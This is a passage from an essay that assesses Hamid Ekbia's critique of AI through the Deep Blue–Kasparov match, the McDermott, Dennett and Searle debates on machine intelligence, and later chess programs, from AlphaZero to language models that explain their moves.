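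The move's effect on Kasparov is much less certain. Silver argues that Kasparov decided such counterintuitive play "must be a sign of superior intelligence", which shook his confidence. In the second game he resigned a position that analysts soon thought he could probably have drawn, which would make sense if he believed the machine saw everything. But he had other reasons to be rattled by then, including the refined move. Andy Boyd, who retells the story in a radio essay, concludes that nobody will ever fully understand how the bug affected Kasparov's play.

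Even if Silver is right, Ekbia's concept fits the case badly. It describes casual observers who are misled by psychological language, such as readers who see richly named pieces of code and imagine the real events behind the names. Kasparov was an expert, and he had only a move on a board to interpret. He looked for a reason behind it, as chess players do when any strong opponent makes a strange move. Deep Blue could calculate further ahead than he could in many positions, so it was sensible to guess that the move had a reason, though on Silver's account the guess was wrong.

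In the second game, Kasparov thought one of Deep Blue's moves was too good for a computer and suspected that a human had intervened. If he was wrong, he gave the machine too little credit, so a tendency to give machines too much credit can't explain his mistake.

Ekbia also describes the Attribution Fallacy, people's uncritical acceptance that a program is dealing with real-world situations. His example is a program that supposedly explains why a shuttle launch failed. Readers assume it has a picture of the rocket and launch pad like their own, when it may have only a few symbols. Chess leaves little room for this mistake, because a position consists only of the pieces, their squares and the rules, and Deep Blue had all of these. The fallacy could arise only if someone assumed that a machine that beat Kasparov must also be able to handle a business negotiation or a war.

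The bug itself would probably not trouble Ekbia. He regards errors as a normal part of technical work and asks whether people respond by examining the assumptions that caused the problem or by looking for a quick fix. Hoane's repair was presumably a quick fix, but with the next game coming up, it is hard to see what else he should have done.

### Ekbia's later writing

Ekbia still describes the tension between science and engineering as the recurring theme of *Artificial Dreams*. On his website, For a Better Future, he writes that the book remains relevant because people are again disputing what AI is. His work has moved towards politics and economics. In *Heteromation*, he and Bonnie Nardi examine computer systems that depend on unpaid human labour while the machines get the credit. The grandmasters who prepared Deep Blue's openings were hired experts, so they don't fit that description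 exactly, but the book reflects his older suspicion of stories that leave out the people around a machine.

Ekbia's concern with how people talk about machines has grown stronger since the earlier book, and is now prompted by large language models. In *Language in the Godless Age of AI*, Schuster and Ekbia (2025) argue that people have come to treat language as a technology, and technology as a language through which some perfect intelligence might speak. They blame this confusion for the quasi-religious tone of current debates about AI. The abstract does not use the earlier book's division between engineering and scientific practice.

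## Objections to Ekbia's reading, and the evidence of later chess programs

The best-known arguments about whether Deep Blue was intelligent came before Ekbia's book, so none of them is a reply to him. AI researchers held a workshop on the match the year it was played, and AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997) includes papers titled "Deep Blue is Still an Infant" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough".

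In his prologue, Ekbia arranges philosophical critics of AI along a line from "total embrace", where he puts Daniel Dennett, to "totally dismissive", where he puts John Searle. He places his own criticism in a separate class, which he calls reflexive. He refers readers to the chapter on Deep Blue for Searle's view that the signs in a computer have no meaning.

### McDermott on blind search

After Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996, Drew McDermott told his introductory AI students at Yale that computers would need many years to challenge the best players. Three days after Deep Blue proved him wrong, the New York Times ran a short version of his article calling the machine a "little bit" intelligent.

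He wouldn't go further than that because Deep Blue was so narrow. It couldn't recognise a chess piece, let alone pick one up, and it couldn't talk about the game it had just won. But he rejected the more common argument that, because it went through millions of moves "blindly", it had no intelligence at all.

If we explain clever behaviour by pointing to a clever part inside, we still have to explain that part's cleverness. A full explanation therefore has to reach steps that aren't intelligent, as the firing of a single neuron presumably isn't. Anyone who watched an intelligent computer step by step would find its steps as blind as Deep Blue's. This is a good argument that blind steps don't rule out intelligence. But a pocket calculator works by blind steps too, so we can't tell which machines are intelligent from the blindness of their steps.

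When McDermott also asked people how they knew that grandmasters don't examine 200 million positions a second, they usually answered that grandmasters aren't aware of doing so. He thought this was worthless as evidence, because people are unaware of almost everything that goes on in their minds. Nobody knows by introspection how they recognise a spoken word, for example. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati passed the article on to his students in an email, *Is DeepBlue intelligent?* (2009), and picked out the line "Introspection is a lousy way to theorize about thinking".

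This is a fair warning about de Groot's experiments, in which players reported their thoughts aloud. It applies less to Chase and Simon, who measured how many pieces players put back and how long they paused. McDermott himself suspected that grandmasters don't search as Deep Blue did, and suggested that they may instead compare the position with some 10,000 they have studied. This is close to Chase and Simon's theory. A computer that openly did the same would look just as mechanical as Deep Blue.

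McDermott compared denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess to denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had used the same comparison a year earlier for nearly the opposite purpose. McDermott likens thinking to flying, which birds and aircraft do in different ways, while Hofstadter likens deep thinking to flapping, which an aircraft doesn't need in order to fly. The comparison can't settle the matter because they disagree about whether "thinking" refers to a result or to one way of getting it.

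### Dennett on Kasparov's brain

Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, went further than McDermott in MIT Technology Review (2007). He saw no evidence yet that Kasparov's methods were very different from Deep Blue's. He argued that, as far as anyone knew, Kasparov's brain was a massively parallel search engine with outstanding techniques for pruning unpromising branches. Neurons know nothing about chess, he reasoned, so whatever they do must be "brute force of one sort or another". In his view, saying that Kasparov used intuition meant only that Kasparov didn't know how he found his moves.

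Dennett also answered the complaint that engineers had done much of Deep Blue's analysis in advance. He replied that Kasparov had likewise inherited hundreds of thousands of person-years of analysis from players, coaches and books. Bobby Fischer, a former world champion, had proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, which would make memorised openings almost useless. Dennett thought it was far from clear whether this would help people or computers more.

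Dennett's argument depends on a very broad sense of "brute force". If any work by unintelligent parts counts, then brains use brute force, but so does every other working system. In the narrower sense of a vast, barely selective search, Kasparov didn't use it. Dennett nearly concedes this, because he accepts that Kasparov could ignore huge parts of the tree that Deep Blue had to go through one by one, but he treats this as a difference in the shape of the search. A theory of human chess most needs to explain how a master knows what to ignore, and Chase and Simon had published evidence about this in 1973.

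### Searle's chess room

Searle took the other side in April 1999, when he reviewed a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that Kasparov was consciously studying a board and planning his strategy. Nothing remotely like that happened in Deep Blue, he argued, because it only shuffled symbols that its programmers used to represent pieces and moves, and it could have shuffled them the same way if they had represented dance steps.

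To support this, Searle adapted his Chinese Room, a thought experiment about language. A man who doesn't know chess sits in a room. People hand him symbols that, unknown to him, describe chess positions. He looks up each one in a rule book and hands back other symbols. If the book is good enough, he wins games, and the people outside think he understands chess. He doesn't, although he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concluded that no computer understands chess just by running a program, and that Deep Blue was "of no interest whatever" for human psychology.

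In a reply in The New York Review of Books that May, Kurzweil argued that the man is only the central processor and that the understanding belongs to the whole system, just as Kurzweil himself understands English although none of his neurons do. Searle answered that if the man can't get from the symbols to their meaning, neither can the whole computer. This answer doesn't settle their disagreement, which was about whether a whole can understand what its parts don't.

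Chess is also an awkward example for Searle. The Chinese word for rain refers to something outside the room, but a bishop in chess is defined almost entirely by how it moves. If a program handles its symbol for the bishop exactly as the rules require, it is hard to say what meaning is missing, apart from a player's conscious experience. Searle has good reason to deny that winning at chess is evidence of such experience.

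The exchange also showed that Kurzweil had made a large claim for Deep Blue. He protested that he had cited the machine only to contrast human and machine approaches. Searle then quoted Kurzweil's book, which suggested one could say that Deep Blue was "indeed thinking through the implications of each move" and that Kasparov was the one without much time to think.

### Which objections reach Ekbia

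McDermott and Dennett were answering people who thought that Deep Blue could not be intelligent because of how it worked. Ekbia does not argue this in his prologue. He asks whether the claims made for a system match what it does, and a machine that works by blind steps can pass that test. He can therefore accept McDermott's main point and keep his own. He also cites a 1976 paper by McDermott for the complaint that psychological language hides the gaps in AI.

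Dennett's argument comes closer to succeeding. If Kasparov and Deep Blue both searched and pruned, the machine had something in common with human players, and the claim that it had no bearing on how they think is too strong. But people already knew that chess players look ahead and ignore bad moves, so the match added little. Dennett's remark about coaches and books, however, supports Ekbia's objection to leaving human society out of an account of intelligence.

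McDermott and Ekbia disagree more seriously about what AI is for. McDermott thought the field had matured by giving up on breakthroughs and collecting small, solid results. Even if it never reached a theory of intelligence, he thought, it would still produce useful theories of more limited abilities. Ekbia sees the same history as a loss. He writes that mainstream AI "has diverged enormously from the original vision of understanding human cognition". In McDermott's view, it is unfair to hold a chess machine to that vision. He has the better case on this point, because IBM's engineers never promised to explain the mind.

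Searle's argument supports the opposite objection to Ekbia. If no program's symbols mean anything, then every claim that a program understands something is false, and there is no need to compare the claims made about each system with what it achieved. Ekbia's method is useful only if some of these claims are better than others.

### AlphaZero

Deep Blue's team set most of its evaluation by hand. Twenty years later, DeepMind built AlphaZero, a program that learned its own evaluation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no human games. For each position, its neural network produces a probability for every move and an estimate of the result, where a loss is −1, a draw 0 and a win +1. A search then follows lines that the network rates highly or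 that have been explored little so far.

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Training adjusted the network to reduce (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's prediction of that result, p is the network's move probabilities, and π is the share of the search spent on each move. The first term shrinks as the network predicts results better, and the second shrinks as its move probabilities get closer to what the search found. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better examples for further training.

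AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the computer champion of 2016, after four hours of training. In 100 games at a minute a move, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish used alpha-beta search and a handmade evaluation, much as Deep Blue had. It examined 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined 80,000. Silver and colleagues called AlphaZero's method "arguably a more 'human-like' approach to search", of the kind Shannon had proposed.

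A program with better judgement can evidently beat one that examines nearly 900 times as many positions. But the program with better judgement still examined 80,000 positions a second, far more than any person could. It also took enormous computation to acquire that judgement, so DeepMind had moved much of the calculation from the game to the training, where 5,000 specialised processors generated the practice games.

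AlphaZero also weakens one argument for the importance of human society. Deep Blue relied on chess books, grandmasters and recorded games, but AlphaZero used none of them. Although people invented the rules and built the program, it didn't need centuries of chess culture to play superbly. Chess is unusual, however, because a program can determine from the rules who has won, and no such rules exist for judging whether a conversation is good.

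### What grandmasters learned from it

AlphaZero's network nevertheless developed many familiar chess ideas. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tried to predict human concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops, from the network's internal activity. They fitted a simple formula for each concept on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on others. For many concepts, the predictions improved rapidly after about 32,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps. But AlphaZero didn't retrace the history of human opening play, and it tried a wider variety of moves. People and AlphaZero probably share these concepts because the concepts are useful in chess, but the two may use them differently.

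In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lacked. They compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with lines it had rejected, and searched for a pattern in the network's activity that was stronger along the preferred line. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero had not yet learned it but could learn it from examples. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games didn't account for them consistently better than human games did.

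*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, describes a study in which four grandmasters tried to learn chess concepts from AlphaZero. The grandmasters, whom the team thanked by name, were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. One went from 0 correct out of 12 to 5, another from 4 to 7, and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

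In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, so that Black would push a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour matters in one continuation, where White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White comes out ahead there because the pawn move has exposed Black's king, and would be lost without it.

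Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It tested only four grandmasters, with no comparison group studying other positions, so they may partly have learned to look for strange moves. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. Still, the result suggests that strong players can pick up an unnamed pattern from a few examples, which fits Chase and Simon's view of chess skill. Schut and colleagues suspected that the players had passed over AlphaZero's moves because they followed rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early. If so, the habits that let people search so little also make them miss some good moves.

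### Strong chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a program could play without looking ahead. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which gave about 15 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict these estimates. The program scores each legal move, about 30 on average, and plays the best, whereas Deep Blue examined some 23 billion positions in three minutes.

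The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. The rating uses the Elo scale, on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%. The program also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, few of which began from a position in its training data.

Its rating against other programs was only 2299, perhaps because people tend to resign lost positions and its occasional tactical mistakes do more damage against programs. It also had trouble finishing won games, so when its five best moves all looked almost certain to win, the team let Stockfish choose among them. Search still made a large difference. In a tournament between programs, AlphaZero was rated 2470 with a modest search and 1992 when it relied on its position estimates alone.

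Very strong chess therefore doesn't require brute-force search during the game. But the transformer learned from Stockfish, which does search, and annotating the games took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single machine. The experiment makes it more believable that a master could "see" a good move without calculating. It doesn't show that masters do, because people don't learn chess from 15 billion scored moves, as the transformer did.

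### Language models at the board

General language models were poor chess players until recently. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the strongest model tested, OpenAI's o3 on a low reasoning setting, reached a rating of about 758. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated ratings of 2201 for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol, based on 32 games each against chess programs. The two studies used different scales, but the improvement is clearly large.

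McDermott's main reason for calling Deep Blue unintelligent was that it could do nothing but win at chess. These models play respectable chess, discuss the game and do many other things, so that objection doesn't apply to them.

Bhaskar and colleagues also built a specialist model, QUEEN, by connecting a small language model to a chess network based on AlphaZero's approach. In each round of training, QUEEN analysed the positions after its three most promising moves, another model merged the analyses into one explanation, and QUEEN learned from the explanations that passed a check by Stockfish. After seven rounds, its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, just below the median grandmaster's 2730.

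Being better at chess evidently doesn't guarantee being better at explaining it. QUEEN plays far better than GPT-5.6-Sol but gives worse explanations. Its explanations scored 2.76 out of 5 for sound use of chess ideas, against 3.61 for Sol's. Sol was the judge and may have favoured its own style, but Gemini also scored higher than QUEEN, with 3.30.

Ekbia's Generalized Eliza Effect would also lead us to trust a fluent explanation too much. Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether QUEEN was copying its chess network's move and adding an explanation afterwards. In positions with at least five good moves, QUEEN chose a different move from the network 53.8% of the time, so it wasn't just copying. That still doesn't show that the explanation describes how QUEEN chose. If McDermott was right about introspection, we can't assume that a grandmaster's explanation describes how the grandmaster chose,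 either.
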